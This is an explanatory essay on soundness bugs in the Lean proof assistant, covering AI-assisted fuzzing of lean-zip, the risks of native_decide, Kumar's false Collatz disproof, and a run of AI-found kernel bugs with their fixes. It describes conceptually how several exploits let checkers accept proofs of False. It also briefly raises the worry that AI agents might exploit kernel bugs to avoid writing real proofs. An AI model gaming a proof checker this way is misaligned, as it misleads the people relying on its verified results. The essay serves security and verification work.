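The second precedent concerns software rather than mathematics. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Leonardo de Moura publicised the project, and Kiran Gopinathan took the announcement to mean that the program had no implementation bugs. Gopinathan tested that claim over a weekend in April 2026 and published the results in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me.

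Gopinathan had Claude fuzz the program, which means running it on a huge number of random or deliberately malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation from the code, because signs that the program was verified might have made Claude give up early. Removing them shouldn't have changed the program being tested, since Lean drops proofs when it compiles. Gopinathan also removed the optional links to the original C library, so that any fault would lie in the Lean version.

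Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, including ZIP extraction and data compression. It also used several tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known security holes in zlib. After 105,823,818 executions, four inputs had crashed the program.

None of the crashes came from a memory fault in lean-zip's own code. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". It's hard to tell how much the proofs contributed, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, and Claude attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. An unverified Lean program would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

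The most serious fault was in `lean_alloc_sarray`, the runtime function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes and other plain numbers. For n bytes of content it reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array needs a 24-byte header. The machine computes this sum with 64-bit integers, which start again at 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but it comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the function that reads from a file writes past the end of them because it treats the array as having room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. This error is called a heap buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes use it to take control of a program.

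A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow if its header listed the size of the compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 and could affect any program that let outsiders choose how many bytes to read.

The developers fixed the overflow on 14 April. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026) lists the fix as the only change in that release, and *Lean 4.28.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026) brought it to the previous version line the same day. The developers also added checks wherever the runtime calculates how much memory to reserve, so that a similar mistake should stop the program instead of corrupting its memory. They treated this bug as more urgent than the string bug, whose fixes waited about a month for the next regular release. That seems reasonable, since a malicious file could exploit the overflow in an ordinary program.

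The other fault was in lean-zip itself, in the parser that reads ZIP headers. The parser allocated as much memory as the header specified, without first checking that size against the actual file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program, a denial-of-service fault. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. Even the original project had no theorems about the parser, although Gopinathan describes the code under test as "purely the verified code".

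Gopinathan compares this result with the history of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Is a runtime bug a flaw in the proof?

After bumbledraven (2026) shared Gopinathan's article on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called ctmnt objected to its title. ctmnt argued that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code and had admitted this in the article. On this view, the runtime bug was a useful discovery but no reason to doubt the proof.

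ctmnt is right about the proof. As with the string bug, the theorem describes functions in Lean's logic and stays true whatever the compiled program does.

But people who install a verified program want it to behave well on their own computer, and an attacker who takes over that computer can do the same harm whichever layer contained the bug. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker's ZIP file doesn't come from lean-zip's compressor. So even on a perfect runtime, you couldn't use the theorem to predict what happens when you open a malicious file. You would need another theorem that covers the parser.

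Closing the gap in the runtime and compiler would be expensive. Voss (2025), in *Trusting native_decide*, guessed that formally verifying Lean's compiler might cost tens of millions of dollars in labour. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, replied that anyone who wants to trust an executable program from the ground up needs a verified compiler like CompCert or CakeML. He added, "That's not in lean's future". He thinks people can still prove useful things about Lean programs if they assume the compiler is correct.

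Nobody has reported a false proof based on the lean-zip overflow, but in the summer of 2026 a reference-counting bug in the same runtime did reach the kernel.

### Why people use native evaluation

In the discussion that GasStationManager started in December 2025, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked why `native_decide` exists if it sometimes leads to false proofs. "Doesn't this undermine the entire point of Lean?" he wrote. Böving answered that it exists mainly for speed. Compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than reduction, and in most cases it performs the same calculation.

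*A Lean-Certified Proof of K_8(4, 2) = 23* (2026) is about four-letter words over an eight-letter alphabet. It proves that 23 is the smallest number of words one can choose so that every possible word differs from at least one of them in at most two places. Checking the main file with the kernel alone took 143.40 GiB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The project therefore has a switch that lets users run the most demanding parts with `native_decide`. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026), which describes the switch, recommends native mode for development and says the largest kernel checks can take hours.

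The tactic `bv_decide` depends even more on speed. It turns a statement about fixed-width machine numbers into a large logic problem and passes this to a SAT solver, an outside program that specialises in such problems. The solver returns a certificate, which Lean checks with compiled code. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, wrote in the thread Breitner started that users don't have to trust the solver, but they do have to trust the code that checks the certificate. According to Böving, a certificate can take up hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. It would be easy to translate one into an ordinary Lean proof, but the result would be hard for the kernel to process.

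A single theorem can depend on so many native calculations that few readers will check them one by one. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports a final theorem that depends on the three standard axioms and 1,215 more that `native_decide` generated.

### Why Mathlib forbids it

Mathlib does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax* explains that the tactic requires trust in the whole compiler, which is so large and complicated that it's "probably possible to prove False" with it. For a long time, only reviewers enforced this rule. In May 2025, Rothgang (2025) pointed out in *Linter for native_decide* that Mathlib's automated tests didn't enforce it, and wrote a linter, a small program that flags forbidden code.

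Mathlib has reasons to be stricter than a private project. In *About native_decide*, a thread that Moreira-Rosa (2025) opened, Weiyi Wang was happy to use the tactic in personal projects but would be more pessimistic as a Mathlib maintainer. Wang called the idea that Mathlib could be wrong because of `native_decide` "contagious", even if it isn't true. Doubt about one of Mathlib's basic lemmas would spread to all the work that builds on it.

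In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) argued that users of `native_decide` trust more than the compiler, because any library can make the compiler replace one function with another. He described this as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He thought the axiom that then marked native evaluation was useful only to people checking that it was absent. Lean has since given each calculation its own axiom, which helps, but readers still can't tell from the axiom's name which replacements the calculation used.

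The ban hardly affects some mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, could see no situation in which `native_decide` would help him, because the proof is "conceptual, not calculational". The ban would affect other areas more. *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) lists well-known theorems whose proofs reduce to a large calculation, including the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map.

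### The case for trusting it

Mirek Olšák thought that `native_decide` "should eventually become trusted", because the kernel could never compete with fast evaluation. He made this argument in GasStationManager's thread on 22 December, less than a day before cmlsharp reported the array bug. He accepted that the compiler was large and somewhat buggy and that users could add false replacements, but thought both problems were solvable. Developers could eventually verify the compiler. In the meantime, `native_decide` could track which replacements a calculation used and accept only those from a trusted collection.

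Böving rejected the first idea because the developers would have to repair the proofs every time they changed the compiler. He thought it more realistic to build a separate, trustworthy engine for fast calculation. The second idea would stop a dishonest author from adding a false replacement, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the array bug. `Array.foldl` is so basic that any trusted collection would have included it, and the same is true of the string function.

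In Moreira-Rosa's thread, Böving had a better argument for limited trust. Native evaluation can be safe if the author of a tactic controls all the code that runs and an attacker controls only the input. This describes `bv_decide` well, because its checker is fixed and its user can choose only the problem and the certificate. An attacker who wants to prove False with `Array.foldl`, by contrast, can choose the function and a bad stop position. The `bv_decide` checker still has to be free of this kind of bug, but that is a much weaker requirement than every function in every library being free of it.

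Some users underestimate the risk. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (July 2026), an analysis of a competitive trading card game, contains 145 proofs by `native_decide`. It acknowledges that one bug in the code generator could invalidate all of them, but says that "no such bugs have been reported in practice". This may be true of the exact operations in those proofs, but the array bug and Irving's integer bug both came before the paper.

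*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) took more care. The theorem concerns how many multiplications are needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The researchers warned that native evaluation can go wrong if a library of compiled code no longer matches the current definitions. In a toy example, they used an outdated library to get Lean to accept a proof of False. They then selected 744 batches, about one percent of their real calculations, and repeated 382 of them with Lean's interpreter, which doesn't use the compiled library. This is only a partial check, because the interpreter is 45 to 200 times slower and still depends on part of Lean's compiler. But they also produced a second proof that doesn't require trusting the compiler, because the kernel carries out every calculation.

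### Safer ways to calculate

In February 2025, Meiburg suggested keeping `native_decide` but adding an option that would make the tactic fail whenever a calculation used replacement code (Meiburg 2025, *idea*). Wieser pointed out that Lean would then be unable to add natural numbers, because ordinary addition also uses a replacement. Carneiro preferred a command that lists the replacements behind a result, so that users could approve the harmless ones. Someone would have to build the command into the compiler, because compiled files don't record all the steps that produced them.

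Another approach is to use `native_decide` in a first draft and replace it later. Jason Rute recommended this in Voss's thread, and several people have tried it. GasStationManager told Claude to replace the tactic in AI-written solutions to mathematics competition problems, and it eventually succeeded in every case. Moreira-Rosa replaced it by hand in a project on physical units and found the new proof about ten times slower.

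Large calculations can sometimes avoid native evaluation from the start. A whole number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it, and mathematicians conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves this for numbers up to 10¹⁴ without using `native_decide` anywhere. The proof reduces the problem to pairs of powerful odd numbers that are two apart, starting with 25 and 27. It then splits the range into chunks that the kernel can check, finds only seven such pairs, and shows that the number in between is never powerful. For example, 26 is not powerful because it is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

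The developers have also been working on better tactics. Lean's ordinary `decide` tactic, which relies on reduction, couldn't prove that 15 is not a power of a prime. Różowski (2026), in *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, presented a tactic that could prove this for both 15 and an 18-digit number. It calculates in a more efficient order and gives the kernel a proof to check, so it doesn't need an extra axiom or trust in the compiler. It was still experimental when he announced it in February 2026. Morrison hoped that such tools would "wean the AIs off native_decide", since AI systems mostly use it for small calculations. She advised companies to turn `native_decide` off by default in their systems until then.

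These tactics won't help much with gigabyte-sized certificates, which would need a faster kernel. Carneiro said in Voss's thread that nobody had really optimised the kernel, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. But the developers had gradually added more built-in shortcuts for arithmetic to speed it up, and according to Carneiro this had introduced two soundness bugs. A mistake in such a shortcut is worse than a mistake in the compiler, because it can affect proofs that never use native evaluation and `#print axioms` won't reveal it. Rute suggested using lean4lean to prove that each improvement is correct before adding it to the kernel.

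## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, about six weeks before the Trail of Bits post, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that didn't use native evaluation. The proof was Ramana Kumar's published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and its list of axioms showed nothing unusual. The external checker nanoda accepted it too. The proof relied on the kernel soundness bug that Xena's November post mentions.

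The Collatz conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The sequence from 7 climbs as high as 52 before it comes down to 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century, and extensive computer searches have found no exception. To disprove it, someone would have to show that some starting number never reaches 1, either because its sequence gets stuck in a loop that doesn't include 1 or because it grows without limit.

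An AI-assisted disproof didn't sound absurd that week, because on 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Several independent mathematicians then confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

### From a repository to a proof of False

Kumar published his AI-assisted proof on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The developers posted a fix, #14577, an hour later (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before the team merged it.

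Kumar seems to have meant the proof as a stunt. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post by two authors who go by Max and Thomas, he used the bug "cheekily" in the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has a formal proof of its own correctness, so a bug in Lean's unverified kernel was good publicity. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but Lean is supposed to make such review unnecessary.

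### Inductive types and the missing check

The fault was in how the kernel handles inductive types, which include most of the types Lean users define. To define an inductive type, a user lists its constructors, which are the only ways to build a value of that type. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. `List` takes a parameter, the type of the items, so `List Nat` is the type of lists of natural numbers.

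Because a value can only come from a constructor, Lean can derive a rule of induction for each type. To prove something about every natural number, it's enough to prove it for zero and show that it carries over from each number to its successor. False is also an inductive type, but it has no constructors, so it has no valid proofs.

The kernel has to check these definitions because a bad one can be contradictory. Suppose Lean allowed a type `Bad` whose only constructor takes a proof that `Bad` implies False. Any value of `Bad` would then contain a function from `Bad` to False, and applying that function to the value itself would prove False. So `Bad` implies False. Passing this proof to the constructor produces a value of `Bad`, and False follows. Lean rejects this definition, and the kernel needs several other rules to keep out less obvious ones.

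The rules get more complicated when a type appears inside another type in its own definition. Lean calls such a type nested. A standard example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A node with an empty list is a leaf, so the definition makes sense. To check it, the kernel makes a temporary copy of `List` just for trees. If the copy has the name `TreeList`, the kernel now has two plainer types that refer to each other:

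```
Tree:      node : TreeList → Tree
TreeList:  nil  : TreeList
           cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
```

After working with this pair, the kernel changes every `TreeList` back to `List Tree`, so the copy never appears outside the kernel. A discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of Lean's main chat forum, traces these steps.

Now suppose that the list type had a second parameter, a number that serves only as a label, and that the definition of `Tree` used `LabelledList Tree 7`. The constructors of the list hold trees and shorter lists but don't use the label. De Moura calls such a parameter phantom. When the kernel makes its copy, it leaves out the 7. The kernel checked the copy but not the expression that the copy had replaced, so it never checked whether the 7 was a number. Someone could replace the 7 with a meaningless expression, which became part of an accepted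 definition when the kernel wrote the original type back. Kumar's proof used such an expression to derive a contradiction.

The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments. Arthur Adjedj then pointed out that an argument can have the right type and still be wrong. For example, the definition of a type with a parameter w might use a fixed value where w belongs. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* notes that there is no known derivation of False from this example, and leaves open whether a checker should accept it. The developers wrote a further change, #14582, without waiting for a proof of False. It makes the kernel check whether such arguments behave as parameters.

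De Moura stresses that this was an implementation bug, not a hole in the theory behind Lean. Lean's logic has always forbidden the bad definition, but the C++ code failed to enforce the rule. The distinction made no difference to anyone who received a false proof in July, but it meant that the developers could add the missing check without changing the logic.

The bug would also have been very hard to trigger by accident. When a user types a definition in the normal way, Lean's elaborator checks the arguments and catches the bad one. Kumar's proof bypassed this check with metaprogramming, which means writing Lean code that builds definitions and proofs. Such code can pass a definition straight to the kernel. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, reports that if you write the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source text, Lean gives an error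 before the definition reaches the kernel.

### Why comparator and nanoda didn't catch it

Unlike the Fermat "proof", false proofs that use the Collatz bug can't be detected from their lists of axioms. Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, used the bug to build a proof that 0 = 1. He reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) that `#print axioms` listed no axioms for it, and that the kernel accepted the saved proof again when he replayed it.

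Comparator didn't protect users either. A proof that uses this bug can have the right statement and list only permitted axioms, so it passes comparator's checks of both. The export keeps the bad definition as part of the data. Only the last step, in which the kernel rechecks the proof, could then catch the bug, but the standard setup used the same kernel with the same missing check. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 confirm that the bug works even with comparator.

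The Collatz bug was more serious than a kernel bug that the developers had fixed a week earlier, because it defeated the method they recommend for checking proofs from people you don't trust. The earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, could also lead to a proof of False, but only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to slip in a bad proof, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 state that comparator users were safe.

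Running a second kernel, nanoda, should have helped, because Chris Bailey wrote it independently and it checked the argument that the official kernel skipped. But nanoda had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections. A projection takes one field out of a record, such as the year out of a date. It consists of the name of a kind of record, the position of the field and the record itself. Nanoda didn't check that the name matched the record, so it could accept a projection that named one kind of record and contained another.

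Kumar's proof had a faulty projection in the phantom position. The official kernel never checked the projection, while nanoda checked and accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. The fix had been available for about four days when Kumar published his proof, which passed only because the copy of nanoda used to check it was out of date.

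The two programs had separate bugs, but the kernel bug made it much easier to exploit both together. Normally, an attacker needs a false proof that each checker wrongly accepts for its own reasons. Here the official kernel didn't check the types of phantom arguments, so an attacker was largely free to fill those arguments with whatever the other checker got wrong. The notes for 4.32.2 warn about this and tell users who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

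Kumar's proof combined the two bugs soon after the nanoda report, and it isn't settled whether the report played a part. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that strong enough models had recently become available, so different people were finding such bugs at about the same time. If the model had read the report, it needed to discover only one new bug, whereas finding both by itself would be more impressive and more worrying. In either case, people who run an old checker are exposed to every bug made public since they installed it.

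De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This seems right, as long as the second program is independent. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official C++ kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's. According to Lean's page about lean4lean, it probably shares some bugs with the kernel for this reason.

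After the incident, the developers made nanoda run by default on comparator's public website and began tracking its updates daily. They also turned the exploit into a regression test. According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the old kernel from version 4.28.0 accepts the exploit, while the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject it.

### Is there too much in the kernel?

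Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded on 30 July. He said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But he argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that Lean's design had made this kind of failure more likely. He objected to the proof terms that Lean stores and to the number of features in its kernel.

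Isabelle descends from LCF, a system Robin Milner designed about half a century ago. In an LCF-style system, theorems are values in a programming language, and only the kernel's functions can create them. One of these functions might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order. If a program ends up with the theorem "B", every step must have been legitimate, so the system doesn't need to keep a record of the steps.

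Lean does keep a record, the proof term. In April, Paulson (2026) pointed out in *Why not just use Lean?* that Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, and he asked why it keeps such massive terms at all. The usual answer is that another program can recheck them. Paulson replied in July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared keeping the terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

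The Collatz case supports Paulson's argument less well than he thought. He wrote that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error, two days before de Moura explained that the copy of nanoda was out of date. De Moura also reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had since used an AI system to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson had asked for a bad proof that turned up and was exposed by a second checker. Selsam's findings don't quite meet that request because he was looking for mistakes, but they do show that a second checker often catches errors the official kernel misses.

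Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is much stronger. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's 1919 remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". Lean's kernel has inductive types built in as basic rules, whereas Isabelle and its relatives construct inductive definitions from a few principles about sets or functions.

The even numbers are a small example. Take an operation that turns a set S into the set containing 0 and n + 2 for every n in S. Applying it repeatedly, starting with the empty set, gives {0}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, and so on. The even numbers are the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and a proof assistant can prove from its basic principles that such a set exists. Induction also follows. Suppose that 0 has some property and that n + 2 has it whenever n does. Then applying the operation to the set of numbers with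 the property never gives a number outside that set. The smallest unchanged set must therefore lie inside it, so every even number has the property.

If the code for such a construction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects one of the steps and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the code that processes nested types is part of the kernel, so a mistake there can produce a proof of False, as happened in July. Paulson added that several soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq) also came from complicated features inside the kernel.

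Paulson compared this work to breaking rocks. The University of Cambridge's *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*, which lists some of it, describes deriving recursion from basic logic as "surprisingly difficult". In the 1980s he did this for a type theory related to Lean's, then learned that the accepted solution was to add recursion as a new rule. Years later he saw a paper cite his work as if he, too, had added recursion as a rule.

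Paulson linked his two complaints by saying that only systems with proof terms seem to need everything in the kernel. He also admitted that he wasn't sure why type theories like Lean's don't derive such features from something simpler. But a system could store proof terms and still have a small kernel. Someone in an earlier thread in the Zulip Chat Archive hoped to move the construction for nested types out of Lean's kernel and leave only code that checks the result. Breitner's project lean-inductive-models moves in a similar direction by translating inductive types into simpler forms.

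For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommended HOL Light or HOL4, two other proof assistants in the LCF tradition. His "ultimate" choice was Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar's company uses as its checker.

### Should Lean restrict metaprogramming?

Because ordinary source text couldn't trigger the bug, some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write the attack in Lean. De Moura called this "misguided". The elaborator is untrusted by design, and soundness can't depend on an untrusted program to block bad terms. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing a compiled .olean file by hand or changing the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process, and he considers this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms.

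That reply also answers part of Paulson's objection. In an LCF-style system, the rules of the programming language keep other code from forging a theorem. Lean can write the proof to a file for a different program to check on another computer, where the code that produced the proof can't interfere.

A restriction could still help someone who accepts proofs only as source text and compiles them personally, since an attacker then can't supply a compiled file. But that person would be relying on the elaborator to block every bad definition, and the elaborator is much larger than the kernel and changes more often. Lean's tactics are also metaprograms, so a strict ban would make Lean much less useful.

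Thomas argues that metaprogramming also helps defenders. Code that bypasses the normal checks needs distinctive commands, which a reviewer can often find with a text search. Lean users can also write programs that inspect a suspicious proof. A simple one would turn every definition back into source text and try to compile it again. The bad definition in the Collatz proof would fail this test, even though the kernel had accepted it. The test wouldn't replace a correct kernel, because a different exploit might pass, but it's an easy way to find code that needs closer review.

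### The complaint about disclosure

On 2 August, Brossard sent an advisory about the bug to oss-security, a public mailing list for security problems in open-source software. He complained that the Lean project had no SECURITY.md, the file where projects normally explain how to report a vulnerability, and hadn't turned on GitHub's private reporting feature. The bug also had no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability, so he requested one. He rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high.

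Brossard's main concern was software certification. The strictest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. He argued that if a company had used Lean for such a proof, nobody could rely on the proof until someone rechecked it with a repaired kernel. He didn't name any affected products.

The advisory also contained mistakes that could have misled users. Brossard wrote that no stable release included the fix, and told users to install a nightly build, an automatic daily version that has had less testing. But Lean 4.32.2, a stable release with the fix, is dated 28 July, five days before his message. He also listed the affected versions as those up to 4.31.0, which he took to be the latest stable version at the time of the exploit. Version 4.32.1 had come out on 22 July, before Kumar published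 anything, so someone using it could have wrongly concluded from the advisory that they were safe.

He also misidentified the cause as a failure to check the projection. According to Lean's regression test, the projection was "merely the payload" and the actual problem was the unchecked parameter. He presented nanoda's acceptance of the proof as evidence that independent rechecking wasn't enough, without mentioning that a newer version of nanoda would have rejected it.

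None of this addresses his complaint about the missing reporting channel. But a channel probably wouldn't have changed much in July, because Kumar put a working exploit online three days before anyone filed a report. The developers then had a fix ready in an hour, and keeping the report secret by then would have achieved little.

Some security experts doubt that secrecy is still worth much. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argued a month earlier in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that private reports had lost most of their value, because attackers can find the same holes with their own AI models. He was writing about open-source software in general, not Lean. He thinks maintainers should now focus on identifying which reports are real and fixing those quickly. De Moura seems to expect a steady supply of reports. He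 wrote about the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernels.

If he is right, public warnings matter more than private reports. Max and Thomas also want soundness bugs to get CVE numbers, and there is good reason for this even when a fix comes out within hours. For most security holes, updating protects users from new attacks, but a false proof that an old kernel accepted may still be in someone's project after the update. Brossard therefore advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel, which they can only do if they hear about the bug.

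## The AI-assisted search for kernel bugs in summer 2026

The Collatz bug was one of eight soundness bugs that the Lean developers fixed in four releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026. People found all eight with the help of AI. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported six of them, most of which were in the kernel.

In earlier years, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) gives two reasons kernel bugs became a hot topic that summer. AI models had become very good at finding them. AI systems were also writing more and larger Lean proofs, and some people wondered whether an agent might look for a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof. There is plenty of evidence that AI models are good at finding these bugs, but much less that agents cheat in this way.

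### Hulin's bug

Hulin found the first of the eight, #14484, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it three days before Kumar published his Collatz proof.

The bug involved free variables. A proof may temporarily assume a number n, but the finished theorem has to account for n, for example by saying "for every number n". If it doesn't, n is left as a free variable, which refers to an assumption that no longer exists. The kernel already rejected definitions and theorems with free variables, but it didn't check for them in opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs can't use. The fix, #14498, adds that check.

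The gap did not let attackers do anything new. Only a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel could use it, and such a program already has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted, according to Lean's notes on the fix.

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 distinguish two kinds of soundness bugs from that summer. Some worked only from inside the running program, while others survived the export and could make the kernel accept an invalid proof again when it checked the exported file. The second kind is much worse because people who receive proofs from strangers rely on that file.

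### OpenAI's first batch

After the Collatz bug became public, Selsam helped the Lean developers search for more mistakes, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes. The notes for 4.33.0, which came out on 10 August, classify three of them as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. The other two fixed lesser faults.

One of the soundness bugs, #14616, was in the code for nested types, as the Collatz bug was. The kernel gives its temporary copies of types names that contain `_nested`, and a user could choose a clashing name. The kernel now rejects names that contain `_nested`. Another soundness bug, #14609, was in the module system, which controls what a file makes visible to other files. Neither bug affected comparator.

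The third, #14613, did. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the lowest level, Prop, contains the propositions. A user can write a level as a formula, and a formula that looks nothing like Prop may simplify to Prop. The kernel failed to recognise some of these cases. This matters because the kernel applies special rules to propositions, and one of the August bugs depended on those rules.

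Since nanoda caught every mistake in this batch, a comparator user who had also switched it on was safe from all of them.

### Three more routes to a proof of False

Selsam then reported three more bugs, found with OpenAI's internal models, each of which could lead to a proof of False. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), all three need a deliberately constructed input that ordinary source code wouldn't produce. The bugs therefore matter to someone checking a stranger's proof, but they give mathematicians no reason to doubt their own past work.

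**Remembered equality tests (#14806).** The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. If the test returns yes, they are equal, but it can also return no for equal expressions. For example, it may find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet return no for a and c because it could connect them only through b.

To save time, the kernel put expressions it had found equal in the same group. Once it had confirmed a = b and b = c, all three were in one group, so it correctly accepted a = c as well. But it would have rejected a = c if it had compared a and c first, so its results depended on the order of the comparisons.

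An attacker could exploit even a correct answer by using recursors, the rules of induction that the kernel generates for each inductive type. A recursor has a type, which lists what the user must supply, and computation rules, which determine what it returns. For the natural numbers, the user supplies a value for 0 and a function that computes the value for n + 1 from two inputs, n and the value for n. The computation rule must pass both inputs to that function. The exploit used a carefully built definition for which the inconsistent answers produced a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, and this allowed a proof of False.

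The kernel now stores the result for each pair of expressions separately, so a positive result for `a` and `b` no longer affects the result for `a` and `c`. After Selsam's report, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from the bug. Nanoda and Breitner's lean-inductive-models each caught both exploits.

**A "no" that should have been an error (#14807).** Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. This is convenient, but it means the kernel must stop people from extracting data from a proof. For example, one proof that an even number exists might use 2, and another might use 4. If a function could extract the number from each proof, it would return 2 and 4, and since Lean treats the two proofs as equal, 2 would equal 4.

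The kernel therefore restricts projections when the record is a proof. To check whether an expression was a proposition, it worked out the expression's type, simplified that type and checked whether the result was exactly Prop.

For a number or a list, this check correctly returns "no". But with some malformed expressions, the simplification got stuck before it reached a universe. The kernel should have rejected these expressions as meaningless. Instead it returned "no" and didn't apply the restriction, which let the attacker take data out of a proof.

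After the fix, the kernel raises an error if the result isn't a universe. The developers then found that another file had its own copy of the faulty check, next to a comment that the code should use the shared version. They fixed the copy too (#14843) and added a test based on another exploit from OpenAI's models.

Nanoda accepted the false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

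**An overflowing counter (#14838).** The last bug was in the runtime's reference counting. Each object's counter has 32 bits, so with enough references it overflows and wraps around. The runtime may then free an object that the kernel is still using, which is called a use-after-free. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could exploit this to prove False.

The developers adopted a method from Koka, another programming language. When a counter overflows, the runtime freezes the object and stops counting. It may then keep the object in memory longer than necessary, but this is a minor drawback compared with allowing a false proof.

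Nanoda wasn't affected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. A checker written in Lean can't offer the same protection against runtime bugs, however good its logic is.

The following table compares how the three main checkers fared against these bugs and the Collatz bug.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14576 (Collatz) | affected | older version fooled through a separate bug | affected |
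| #14806 (equality tests) | affected | caught both exploits | not reported |
| #14807 (propositions) | affected | affected | believed unaffected |
| #14838 (counter) | affected | unaffected | not reported |

Adding one checker to the official kernel wouldn't have been enough to catch all four bugs, because nanoda failed on #14807 and lean4lean failed on the Collatz bug. In slides from June, Lean (2026) gave the usual argument for having several kernels, that disagreements between them expose bugs none would catch alone. But the official kernel and nanoda gave the same wrong answer on #14807, so there was no disagreement between them to expose the bug. Someone had to build a false proof on purpose to discover that both were wrong.

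### Which version had the fixes?

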